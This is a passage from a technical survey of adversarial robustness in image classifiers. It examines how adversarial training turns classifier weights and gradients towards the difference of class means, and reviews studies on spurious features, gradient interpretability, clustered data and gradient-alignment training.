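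Defending against perturbations orthogonal to the class-separating vector μ can still reduce accuracy. In the running example, the standard classifier uses the direction perpendicular to μ to cancel noise, so fully defending that one direction forces the weights onto μ, with the full loss of accuracy. An ordinary ℓ2 budget always allows a step along the weights themselves, so it never meets the condition for defending without losing accuracy.

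### Data with few underlying dimensions

The cost can also fade because the data are large compared with the budget. Javanmard and Mehrabi assume that k hidden variables generate all d features of an input, with k smaller than d. The hidden vector z follows N(yμ₀, I), and the classifier receives

x = φ(Wz),

where W is a d × k matrix of full rank and φ is a function applied to each coordinate, with a slope of at least some positive constant. They ask how many errors an attack adds for the classifier with the lowest standard error. This number, robust error minus standard error, is called the boundary risk.

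They prove that the boundary risk vanishes as d grows, for ℓp attacks with p ≥ 2, if

ε d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0,

where σ_min(W) is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, the least that W stretches any hidden direction. When φ is the identity and the attack is ℓ2, the reason is simple. The best classifier reconstructs z from x, and a perturbation of length ε moves the reconstruction by at most ε/σ_min(W). For balanced classes its robust error is therefore at most

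Φ( −(‖μ₀‖ − ε/σ_min(W)) ).

If every row of W has length 1 and all singular values are equal, σ_min(W) is √(d/k), so a fixed perturbation budget becomes harmless as d/k grows. Javanmard and Mehrabi quote estimates of about 14 intrinsic dimensions for MNIST's 784 pixels and 35 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In this idealised model, a perturbation would shrink about 7-fold for MNIST and 9-fold for CIFAR-10.

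This result does not depend on the angle. The running example fits the model, with W = diag(1, 0.1) and μ₀ = (2, 2). If we replace each feature with 100 copies, noise included, the standard weights are still at 78.6° to the class-separating vector, but all distances are ten times as large, and the robust error of these weights at ε = 0.257 drops from 15.8% to 0.41%. Under ℓ∞ the copies don't help, because the adversary can change every copy by ε. Accordingly, when the singular values all equal √(d/k), the condition becomes ε√k → 0, which does not depend on d.

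Javanmard and Mehrabi show that not every classifier benefits, since one that uses only the first coordinate of x keeps a positive boundary risk however large d becomes. They also prove that, when φ is the identity, the boundary risk of the adversarially trained linear classifier vanishes under the same condition on W, even though training doesn't require knowing W. As before, training removes any weight in directions that the data never occupy. The theorem concerns only the gap between the adversarial and standard errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the standard error is low.

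In simulations with 100 features, 300 training inputs and ε = 1, the gap shrank towards zero as k fell, whether φ was the identity or one of three non-linear functions. It also shrank for classifiers of artificial digits drawn from low-rank Gaussian mixtures fitted to MNIST. Those digits satisfy the low-dimensional assumption almost by construction, so they are weaker evidence about real images.

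### Features that stop being predictive

All these results assume that test data follow the same distribution as training data. A *core* feature determines the label. A *spurious* feature, such as the background of a photograph, only correlates with it in the training data, and that correlation may fail in other data.

The class-separating vector contains no information about which features are core and which are spurious. Suppose the first feature of the running example, which has the large mean difference, is spurious and loses that difference in a new setting. The standard weights (2, 20) then misclassify 7.9% of inputs, and the robust weights for ε = 0.257, which are proportional to (1, 1), misclassify 42%. If the second feature loses its mean difference instead, the standard weights again misclassify 7.9%, but the robust weights misclassify only 2.3%. Turning towards the class means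 therefore reduces errors under such a shift if the feature with the large mean difference is core, and increases them if it is spurious.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse the harmful case in linear regression. The target is t·x plus noise, where t is non-zero only for core features, and the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σₓ. For weights w, the prediction error has variance

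s² = (w − t)ᵀΣₓ(w − t) + σ²,

where σ² is the noise variance. They show that the adversarial loss equals

(1 − 2/π) s² + ( √(2/π) s + ε‖w‖\* )²,

with ‖w‖\* again the dual norm. Without an adversary, the best weights are t, and spurious features get no weight. Under ℓ2, setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹Σₓt,

the form that appeared earlier for Tanner and colleagues' model. It gives spurious features weight whenever they correlate suitably with core ones. For one core and one spurious feature with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the spurious feature's share of the squared weights is zero at λ = 0 and 26% at λ = 1, and it approaches 39% as λ grows.

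Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and the adversary. If a model uses only core features, the adversary can use its whole budget on them, so the model benefits from spreading its weights over more features. In their experiments with two core and three spurious features, reliance on the spurious features grew with the budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ adversary can perturb additional features without using more of its budget, so spreading the weights doesn't bring the same benefit. Under ℓ∞ attacks, reliance on spurious features grew only when their scale was larger than that of the core features. When Moayeri and colleagues changed the relation between spurious and core features at test time, models that used all the features were consistently more sensitive to the change than models restricted to core features, although the models that used all the features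 sometimes had lower error without the change.

### Backgrounds in image classifiers

To test the prediction on networks, Moayeri and colleagues evaluated 20 image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten were ResNet18s and ten were ResNet50s, with five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets for each architecture.

One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds and measures how much accuracy drops when the backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had larger drops than standard networks. For the ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

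In the Waterbirds test, 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard network when the bird and background didn't match.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, which could explain their lower scores on unusual ones. Two other datasets help separate this explanation from the one based on broken correlations. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to both objects and backgrounds, and accuracy on it was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy for all networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, this fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks. This supports the explanation based on broken correlations,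 although ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background.

Spurious features can also help against attacks as long as they remain correlated with the class. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to class and trained networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack on similarly tinted test images.

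These experiments agree with the linear theory's main point that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds more than ℓ∞ training does. None of them measures an angle to the class means, so they don't show that the same mechanism operates in networks. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, which isn't true of the pixels in a photograph.

Later work has refined the result more than overturned it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites two studies from 2020 for the general view that adversarial robustness doesn't carry over to distribution shift, but it doesn't test that view again. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies Moayeri and colleagues' question for classification instead of regression. Its data have a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one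 that matches it with a fixed probability. For the theory, it replaces adversarial training with fitting a linear classifier and then fitting a second one to data perturbed against the first. It measures robustness to the shift by accuracy on balanced test data, where the spurious feature is uninformative.

The conflict persisted under ℓ2 perturbations. ℓ∞ perturbations, however, improved accuracy on the balanced data when the spurious correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong if the core feature separated the classes more clearly. An ℓ∞ perturbation reduces both features' means by the same amount, so it removes a larger share of the weaker feature's mean. Experiments with ordinary adversarial training gave matching results, but all of them used synthetic data with two features, and the paper leaves tests on real data to future work.

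## Do the gradients of robust neural networks turn in the same way?

When displayed as a picture, the input gradient of a standard image network usually looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network often shows the outline of the object. These pictures don't establish that the gradient has turned towards the line between the class means, as it does in the Gaussian model. None of the studies of image networks below measures the angle between the gradient and that line in pixel space, and theory for two-layer networks includes a case where the more robust network has the larger angle.

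### One gradient for every input

A linear classifier has the same gradient w at every input, but the gradient ∇f(x) of a network with score f(x) changes from input to input. The alignment angle therefore becomes a function θ(x), and the angle of the average gradient can be very different from the average angle. The earlier example had 10,000 features, ‖μ‖ = 100 and noise of σ = 5 in every feature. If the gradient at each input pointed along that input for class +1 and directly against it for class −1, the average gradient would point along μ, at an angle of zero. But each individual gradient would be about 78.7° from μ, because most of a typical input's length of 510 is noise.

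The gradient's direction also depends on which quantity is differentiated. A network with more than two classes has one score per class, and the gradients of a single score, of the difference between two scores and of the loss generally point in different directions. In the two-class linear model, these gradients are all parallel.

Turning the gradient of a linear classifier also turns its boundary, but a network's gradient can change while its boundary stays almost where it was. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared the boundaries of pairs of MNIST networks along directions that fool the first network. That network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the test images. The second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first network's boundary after standard training and 0.63 from it after adversarial training. They concluded that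 the adversarial training of the time had hardly moved the boundary and had mainly damaged the gradient information that attacks use. This effect, called gradient masking, is one reason later researchers train and test against stronger, multi-step attacks.

The difference of class means may also fail to capture how the classes differ. Tramèr and colleagues marked two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. If both signs are equally common in each pixel, the class means are the same there, although the product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly. The gradient of a product ab is (b, a), so it reverses between a 7 with two positive pixels and a 7 with two negative ones. A quadratic classifier came to depend on this product, and changing the signs in the central pixels fooled it, but ordinary gradient attacks didn't.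 The reverse was true of a linear classifier.

### Four meanings of alignment

Researchers have compared the gradients of networks with four different things, and often call the result alignment in each case.

| The gradient is compared with | What the comparison needs | Counterpart in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| The difference of class means | Labelled data | The angle θ |
| The input image itself | A choice of which pixel value counts as zero | The angle between w and x |
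| The data manifold | A model of which images are natural | The share of w in directions where the data vary |
| What people recognise | Viewers and a way of displaying gradients | None |

The first two comparisons can give opposite results. In the example with 10,000 features, a classifier with weights μ has θ = 0, but its gradient is about 78.7° from a typical input. Subtracting the average image from all inputs before training also changes the angle between the gradient and the input, but not the difference of class means.

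The data manifold is the small part of pixel space that natural images occupy. In the running example both features vary, so the manifold is the whole plane. Every gradient lies in it, including the standard gradient, which is at 78.6° to the class-separating vector. Measuring how close a gradient is to the manifold therefore can't replace measuring θ.

### Moving digits along the difference of means

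Tramèr and colleagues tested whether shifting images along the difference between class means fools nonlinear classifiers. They trained four kinds of classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, then moved each test image a Euclidean distance of 4 towards the other class's mean. The correct digit remained obvious, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

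Each classifier has the form w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into features and w is the weight vector of the last layer. The table gives the cosine between w and the difference between the class means of φ(x).

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Cosine in feature space | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | 57° |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | 59° |
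| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | 47° |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | 38° |

Only the first row gives an alignment angle in pixel space, since the linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves. That angle, 57°, falls within the range that Tanay and Griffin found for support vector machines on the same digits. For the other classifiers, the input gradient is w multiplied by the derivatives of φ, and these derivatives can turn the gradient a long way. The convolutional network had the smallest angle in feature space, yet the shift affected it least.

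We can't infer the angle θ between the gradient and the line between the class means from the drop in accuracy either. When a linear classifier's boundary passes midway between the means, shifting the inputs in one class by ε along that line towards the other mean reduces the distance from the class mean to the boundary from ‖μ‖ cos θ to (‖μ‖ − ε) cos θ. For any θ below 90°, this distance reaches zero at ε = ‖μ‖. A large drop in accuracy shows that the shift was long compared with the separation of the means and that the classifier responds to it to some degree.

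Tramèr and colleagues prove that the shift fools a classifier on some inputs if w has a sufficiently positive cosine with the feature-space difference and φ maps the shift into feature space with little distortion. For a linear classifier, the second condition reduces to ε ≥ ‖μ‖. The linear classifier met it at ε = 4, so the digit means were at most 8 apart. Its cosine was 0.55, so the means were on average at most 2.2 from its boundary. The quadratic classifier and the fully connected network also met the second condition. The convolutional network didn't, but the shift still made it misclassify 24% of images.

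A similar shift also worked outside image data, on DREBIN, a collection of Android applications for malware detection. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features on average reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a network. These experiments show that networks respond to the difference of class means. They don't compare standard with adversarially trained networks, so they don't show whether adversarial training strengthens that response relative to others.

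### Gradient pictures and what they leave out

Tsipras and colleagues published influential pictures of gradients in the same 2018 paper as the task with one strong and many weak features. They computed the gradient of the loss at test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, for standard networks and for networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. The standard networks' gradients looked noisy, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other features that people recognise. This comparison is by eye, and it depends partly on how the gradients are displayed, because they clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for colour images.

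Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that the pictures look better because adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with a generative network and found that adversarially trained networks had gradients closer to it. The idea resembles Tanay and Griffin's account of boundaries that tilt towards directions in which the data barely vary. But many directions follow the manifold, and the difference between the class means, which are blurred average images, needn't be one of them.

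Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compared the gradient with the input image. For a gradient g at input x, their measure is

|g·x| / ‖g‖,

the length of the image's projection onto the gradient. For a linear classifier without an intercept, this is the distance from x to the boundary. The signed distance averages to ‖μ‖ cos θ, so in the linear model the measure does contain the alignment angle.

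The link doesn't hold in a network, because each image has its own gradient and the average no longer separates into one weight vector and one mean. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on local sensitivity instead of adversarial examples, so their results concern robustness in general and don't isolate the effect of an ℓ2 budget in adversarial training. They found that robustness and alignment with the image tended to rise together, but less strictly than in the linear case, and they attributed the difference to the networks' non-linearity.

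Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether large gradients mark the pixels most useful for prediction, rather than judging the gradients by eye. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and trained new networks on each set of reduced images. If large gradients do mark the useful pixels, networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate. On four image datasets, the gradients of adversarially trained networks passed this test, while those of standard networks could fail it badly.

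They also built a data set in which the informative pixels are known. Each image has two blocks. One, chosen at random, contains a digit, and the other contains an uninformative pattern. The gradients of robust models concentrated on the block with the digit, while those of standard models also highlighted the other block, as though the digit's features had leaked into it.

This success differs from the linear one because of the class means. The digit is equally often in either block, so the difference of class means has the same digit-shaped pattern in both. An ideal gradient that had this pattern only in the correct block would be at 45° to the difference of means. A gradient at 0° would have the pattern in both blocks and so would fail to locate the digit.

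### Robustness away from the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) extended the manifold explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They propose that gradients become recognisable when a network is more robust to perturbations that leave the data manifold than to those along it, a condition they call off-manifold robustness.

The gradient at an image is the sum of a part g_on along the manifold and a part g_off perpendicular to it. If perturbations are small, random noise of variance τ² in every perpendicular direction produces a mean squared change in the score of τ²‖g_off‖², and the same noise along the manifold produces one of τ²‖g_on‖². If the first change is much smaller than the second, g_off must be much shorter than g_on, so the gradient points nearly along the manifold.

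The ridge term similarly shrinks the standard weights by the largest fraction along axes where the data hardly vary. If we call these directions off-manifold, ℓ2 training makes the linear classifier more robust off the manifold, as Srinivas and colleagues propose for networks.

The accounts differ when a low-variance direction is informative. Srinivas and colleagues define the manifold by the part of the image that determines the class, and they show that the most accurate possible classifier satisfies off-manifold robustness. In the running example, training against an adversary turns the learned classifier away from the direction of the most accurate one. The second feature is informative, so its small variance alone doesn't put it off the manifold as they define it.

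The two accounts also differ in their predictions for large budgets. According to Srinivas and colleagues, too much robustness makes a network insensitive along the manifold as well, which harms both its accuracy and the perceptual quality of its gradients. In the Gaussian model, θ keeps falling until the budget is large enough to merge the classes. If the perceptual quality of a network's gradients got worse while θ(x) continued to fall, the two accounts would describe different effects.

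Srinivas and colleagues quantified perceptual alignment by measuring how similar a classifier's gradients were to those of a generative model. Off-manifold robustness correlated well with this similarity for networks trained with adversarial examples, random noise, or a penalty on the gradient's length.

A calculation in the Gaussian model suggests why robust classifiers might resemble such generative models. Diffusion models, a common kind, learn the gradient of the log-density of noisy data. If the noise has variance τ², the gradient for class +1 minus the gradient for class −1 is

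2(Σ + τ²I)⁻¹μ,

which is the direction of the robust classifier with ridge term λ = τ². For this idealised data, a robust classifier and a diffusion model at the matching noise level agree exactly on the direction that separates the classes. At low noise, that direction can be far from μ.

### When each class consists of clusters

Real images of one class rarely cluster around a single mean. The class of animals, for example, includes cats, frogs and horses, and the average of their images resembles none of them. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study classes made up of several clusters. The K cluster centres in their data have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another, and the noise around each centre is small and equal in all directions.

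Suppose that half of the clusters belong to each class. Any two centres are √2 apart, but averaging brings the class means within 2/√K of each other. For K = 20, the distances are 1.41 and 0.45. Let S₊ and S₋ be the sums of the centres in the two classes. One classifier that Min and Vidal examine is a network with two neurons,

F(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The other has a separate neuron for each centre and raises the output of each ReLU to a power p. Both are almost always right on unperturbed inputs when the dimension is high enough.

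Their robustness differs greatly. A step of length r from a centre in class +1, against the direction S₊ − S₋ that joins the class means, lowers the first term of F by r√K/2 and raises the second by the same amount, so the score falls from 1 to 0 at r = 1/√K. Min and Vidal prove that attacks slightly longer than this defeat F on nearly all inputs. When p is at least 2, the classifier with separate neurons withstands attacks of length up to almost √2/2. With 20 clusters, these limits are 0.22 and 0.71.

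The gradient of the less robust classifier, F, is better aligned with the difference of class means than that of the more robust one, which is the opposite of what the linear theory would suggest. At inputs near a centre of class +1, the gradient of F is either S₊ − S₋, which is exactly aligned with the difference of class means, or S₊ alone, which is at 45° to it, depending on whether the noise activates the second neuron. The more robust classifier's gradient is close to the nearest centre. Its cosine with the difference of class means is about 1/√K, so with 20 clusters the angle is about 77°.

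In this example, a network gains robustness by turning its gradient away from the line between the class means, which a linear classifier can't do. The limit 1/√K is half the distance between the means, the upper bound that Fawzi and colleagues proved for accurate linear classifiers. The vector joining the means also lies in an eigenspace of each class's covariance, so the ridge formula would leave the weights aligned with it at every budget.

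The gradient also no longer gives the direction of the smallest successful attack. From the centre c₁ of one cluster, the nearest point on the more robust classifier's boundary lies halfway to a centre of the other class. The step to that point is at 45° to −c₁, the direction in which the score falls fastest at c₁.

### Which of these networks does training find?

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, an earlier paper on the same problem from 2022, shows that training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can lead to a fragile ReLU network even when a far more robust one exists. The proof relies on the known result that such training tends to approach a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem in parameter space. A large margin in parameter space means a large distance from the inputs to the boundary for a linear classifier, but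 not necessarily for a network.

On the cluster data, we can compare how large a ReLU network's parameters must be to score 1 at every centre of class +1 and −1 at every centre of class −1. If we measure a neuron's size as the length of its input weights times the size of its output weight, the two neurons in F have size √(K/2) each. With 20 clusters, their total is 6.3, compared with 20 for a network with a separate unit-length neuron per cluster. A preference for small parameters therefore favours the network that averages.

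*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, after a moderate number of steps, ordinary gradient descent brings each neuron's weights close to a multiple of the average of the cluster centres in its class. The network is then accurate but fragile. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights and small starting weights, trained on data whose dimension is much larger than the number of clusters.

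More detailed labels can change this. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the network to predict each input's cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learned the individual cluster centres. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then gave a classifier whose robustness was of the best possible order of magnitude. Detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness, because some fragile networks also predict every cluster correctly. The theorem depends on gradient descent not finding one of those networks.

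They looked for the same behaviour in CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They took a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with two new layers and trained only those. With two labels, each neuron's weights had similar cosines with the average features of all five classes in its group. With ten labels, each set of weights matched mainly one class. These cosines refer to features inside the pretrained network, so they don't give the angle of any pixel gradient. In a separate test on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch with ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 attacks than networks trained with two.

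Changing the neurons works as well. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that gradient flow learns the individual centres without adversarial examples if each neuron computes

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1), with p > 2.

Early in training, when all weights are tiny, each neuron turns in a direction that increases the sum of cₖ^p over the clusters of its class, where cₖ is the cosine between its weights and centre k. The squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1. With p = 1, as in an ordinary ReLU network, the sum is largest when all the cosines are equal, so the neuron turns towards the average of the centres. With p > 2, the sum is largest when one cosine is 1, so the neuron turns towards a single centre. For ten centres and p = 3, the average direction gives 0.32 and a single centre gives 1. At p = 2 both give 1, which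 is why the threshold lies there.

Min and Vidal also prove that no classifier can reliably withstand attacks of length √2/2, and that the trained network comes arbitrarily close to this limit as the noise shrinks. The most accurate classifier is nearly as robust, because it effectively assigns each point to the nearest centre. Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on this data.

In an experiment with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a network with p = 3 came close to the limit. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with a different standard activation and logistic regression fell short. The theorem assumes squared error and requires every neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, or clearly away from all of them. Random starting weights in high dimensions don't meet this condition, but in experiments training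 from them still found the robust classifier.

These theorems constrain what adversarial training could achieve on such data, although none of them analyses it. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and cannot withstand attacks longer than 1/√K, so any network that does must have a gradient that changes between clusters. The theorems do not establish whether adversarial training of an ordinary ReLU network finds the individual centres.

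### When every training image has its own gradient

At the extreme of the division into clusters, each training image is its own cluster. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They call a data set sparse for a family of models if the models can change the loss on one training input without affecting the others. A classifier is normal-aligned if the gradient of every class score at a training input is a multiple of that input.

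Their result on robustness follows from the distance formula. Near a training input x of class +1, approximate the network by a linear function w·z + b. The distance from x to the boundary of this function is

‖x‖ cos φ + b/‖w‖,

where φ is the angle between w and x. With a limit on b/‖w‖, the distance is greatest when w points along x. A linear classifier has to use the same w for all inputs, and its average distance is greatest when w points along μ. The two results apply the same principle, and they recommend different directions because a network can choose a new w for each input.

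The calculation covers only the linear approximation at x, which may stop being accurate long before the boundary. In the example with 10,000 features, normal alignment would imply a distance to the boundary of about 510 for a typical input with b = 0. But two typical inputs of opposite classes are only about 735 apart, so at least one of them must be within about 367 of a real boundary. The theorem guarantees nothing for new inputs, and the weights μ remain optimal for those in the example because its noise is equal in all directions.

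Walker and colleagues measure normal alignment as the average absolute cosine between the input and the direction to which the network's scores respond most. On a subset of MNIST, this cosine fell as they added altered copies of the training images. That fits the averaging argument, since more similar images then have to share a gradient. Among networks trained robustly on subsets of CIFAR-10, the cosine was higher for larger networks. This experiment varies network size and the amount of data, but doesn't compare robust with standard training.

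A more direct comparison uses kernel machines on tabular data. Walker and colleagues started a method called recursive feature machines from the covariance of the inputs instead of an identity matrix. The average cosine rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack could flip fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. They liken the modified machines to adversarially trained ones, but they did not use adversarial training. The change also does not fit the linear account, which links a less fragile gradient to the class means and does not involve the individual input.

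### How large is the region that a network assigns to a class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the word "alignment" in yet another sense. They take the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and compare its effective dimension with that of natural images of the class. To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network reaches 90% confidence.

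One of their two estimates of dimension is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, divided by the sum of the eigenvalues' squares. It equals the number of dimensions if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. Across 18 networks, it fell as robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose, but even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250.

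For a linear classifier, this quantity barely depends on θ. Following the gradient moves every starting image along w and, apart from the limits on pixel values, leaves the variation in all other directions unchanged. The ratio therefore stays near the full number of dimensions whether w points along μ or almost perpendicular to it. The ratio that shrinks in robust networks measures a property of the curved region they assign to a class, and the Gaussian model has no equivalent.

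The choice of threshold complicates the comparison between networks. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on test images, while robust ones typically reach only 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore selects images on which the robust networks are unusually confident, which may explain part of the fall in dimension.

The samples also limit what one can conclude from gradient pictures. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, following the gradient from noise still produced images that looked like noise in every class. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for much more robust networks, in classes with a low participation ratio. Tsipras and colleagues started from a natural photograph, which, unlike noise, has an outline for the gradient to follow.

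In one further test, Salvatore and colleagues measured the angles between the main directions in which natural images vary and those in which the sampled images vary. The agreement rose slightly with robust accuracy but stayed close to what random directions would give.

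## Does an aligned gradient make a classifier robust or its explanations faithful?

Even for a linear classifier, a smaller alignment angle doesn't always mean fewer errors under attack. In the running example at ε = 0.257, weights along μ are slightly less robust than the best weights, because the inputs vary more in that direction. At smaller budgets, weights along μ are less robust than even the standard weights.

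At ε = 0.102, the robust error is 2.8% for the aligned weights (those along μ), 1.8% for the standard weights (2, 20) and 1.3% for the best weights. The aligned boundary is five times as far from the class mean as the standard one, but the inputs vary seven times as much perpendicular to it, with a standard deviation of 0.995 instead of 0.141. More of them therefore lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Above an ε of about 0.13, the aligned weights are more robust than the standard ones.

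Whether the aligned classifier is more robust also depends on the measure of robustness. Fawzi and colleagues used the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. This average is about 2.0 for the aligned weights and 0.4 for the standard ones, so the aligned classifier is far more robust by that measure, even though an adversary limited to small perturbations fools it more often.

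### Training networks for aligned gradients

For neural networks, the obvious test is to train for aligned gradients directly and then attack the result. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this for perceptually aligned gradients, which look to people like features of the class concerned. Their training uses only unperturbed images and minimises

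cross-entropy + β Σ_c ( 1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x)) ),

where f_c is the network's score for class c, g_c(x) is a target direction, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term constrains the direction of each gradient but not its length.

Three of their four kinds of target have the form r_c − x, which points from the image x to a representative r_c of class c. The representative is an arbitrary training image of the class, the class mean, or the image nearest to x in a limited sample of the class. The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, which estimates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images with and without a class label. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the estimate without the label from the estimate with it gives an estimate of the gradient of the log-probability of the class given the noisy image.

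Ganz and colleagues first altered test images to raise the probability of a chosen class and judged by eye whether features of that class appeared. They then measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It includes one that uses no gradients, which matters because a method that shapes gradients might seem robust only because it misleads gradient-based attacks. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network.

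| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one arbitrary image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

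The pattern held on other data. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 66.0% with diffusion targets, 58.9% with class means and 46.0% after ℓ2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 29.3%, 19.9% and 30.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, diffusion targets gave 25.2%, class means 19.2% and standard training 2.4%. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.0% with diffusion targets but only 13.7% with class means.

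Raising β made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to ℓ2 adversarial training also raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% under ℓ2 attack and from 19.6% to 23.5% under ℓ∞ attack.

A two-dimensional example in the same paper shows one way this can work. All inputs lie on a line, in clusters that alternate between the two classes. A standard network classified every unperturbed test input correctly but misclassified all of them under attack with perturbations of length up to 15. Its boundary ran close to the line of data, much like the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. With nearest-neighbour targets, the network still classified every unperturbed input correctly and got 75.5% of attacked inputs right. Boundaries midway between the clusters would do better, because they would be about 22 from each cluster centre and would withstand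 nearly all such attacks.

Ganz and colleagues changed only the training objective and the networks became robust, so these experiments are evidence that the change caused the robustness. The experiments don't show that the networks became robust because their gradients looked meaningful to people. For Gaussian data, for example, the diffusion targets point along the robust direction, as the previous section's calculation implies, so they already contain the direction that adversarial training would find at the matching budget. Ganz and colleagues chose medium noise levels because low ones gave meaningless gradients and high ones gave gradients unrelated to the image. In the linear model, choosing the noise level amounts to choosing a ridge term.

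### Gradients that can change without changing predictions

Aligned gradients can't guarantee robustness if one can change them freely without changing the classifier's answers. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that this is possible for standard classifiers without affecting cross-entropy loss or accuracy.

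For class-score gradients, also called logit gradients, a short argument is enough. Networks usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c(x) = e^(f_c(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x)).

Adding the same function h(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged at every input, because the factor e^(h(x)) cancels. Standard and robust error therefore stay the same too. But each class-score gradient changes by ∇h(x), and we can choose h freely. We could make all the class-score gradients of a fragile network look like the input image, or make those of a robust network look like noise.

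The ambiguity does not affect the loss or the difference between two class scores, because h cancels in both. The score of a two-class linear classifier is such a difference, so the alignment angle does not change. The gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues do not change either, because they show gradients of the loss.

Bojan and colleagues add that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients. This argument doesn't hold for a shared function h, which leaves the loss unchanged on attacked inputs as well.

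The same freedom complicates the class-mean experiment, because Ganz and colleagues apply their alignment term to class scores. The targets r_c − x all include −x, which is the gradient of h(x) = −½‖x‖². At a typical input in the earlier example with 10,000 features, −x has a cosine of 0.98 with the class-mean targets of both classes. A network could therefore nearly satisfy the alignment term by adding a large multiple of h to both scores, whatever its angle θ.

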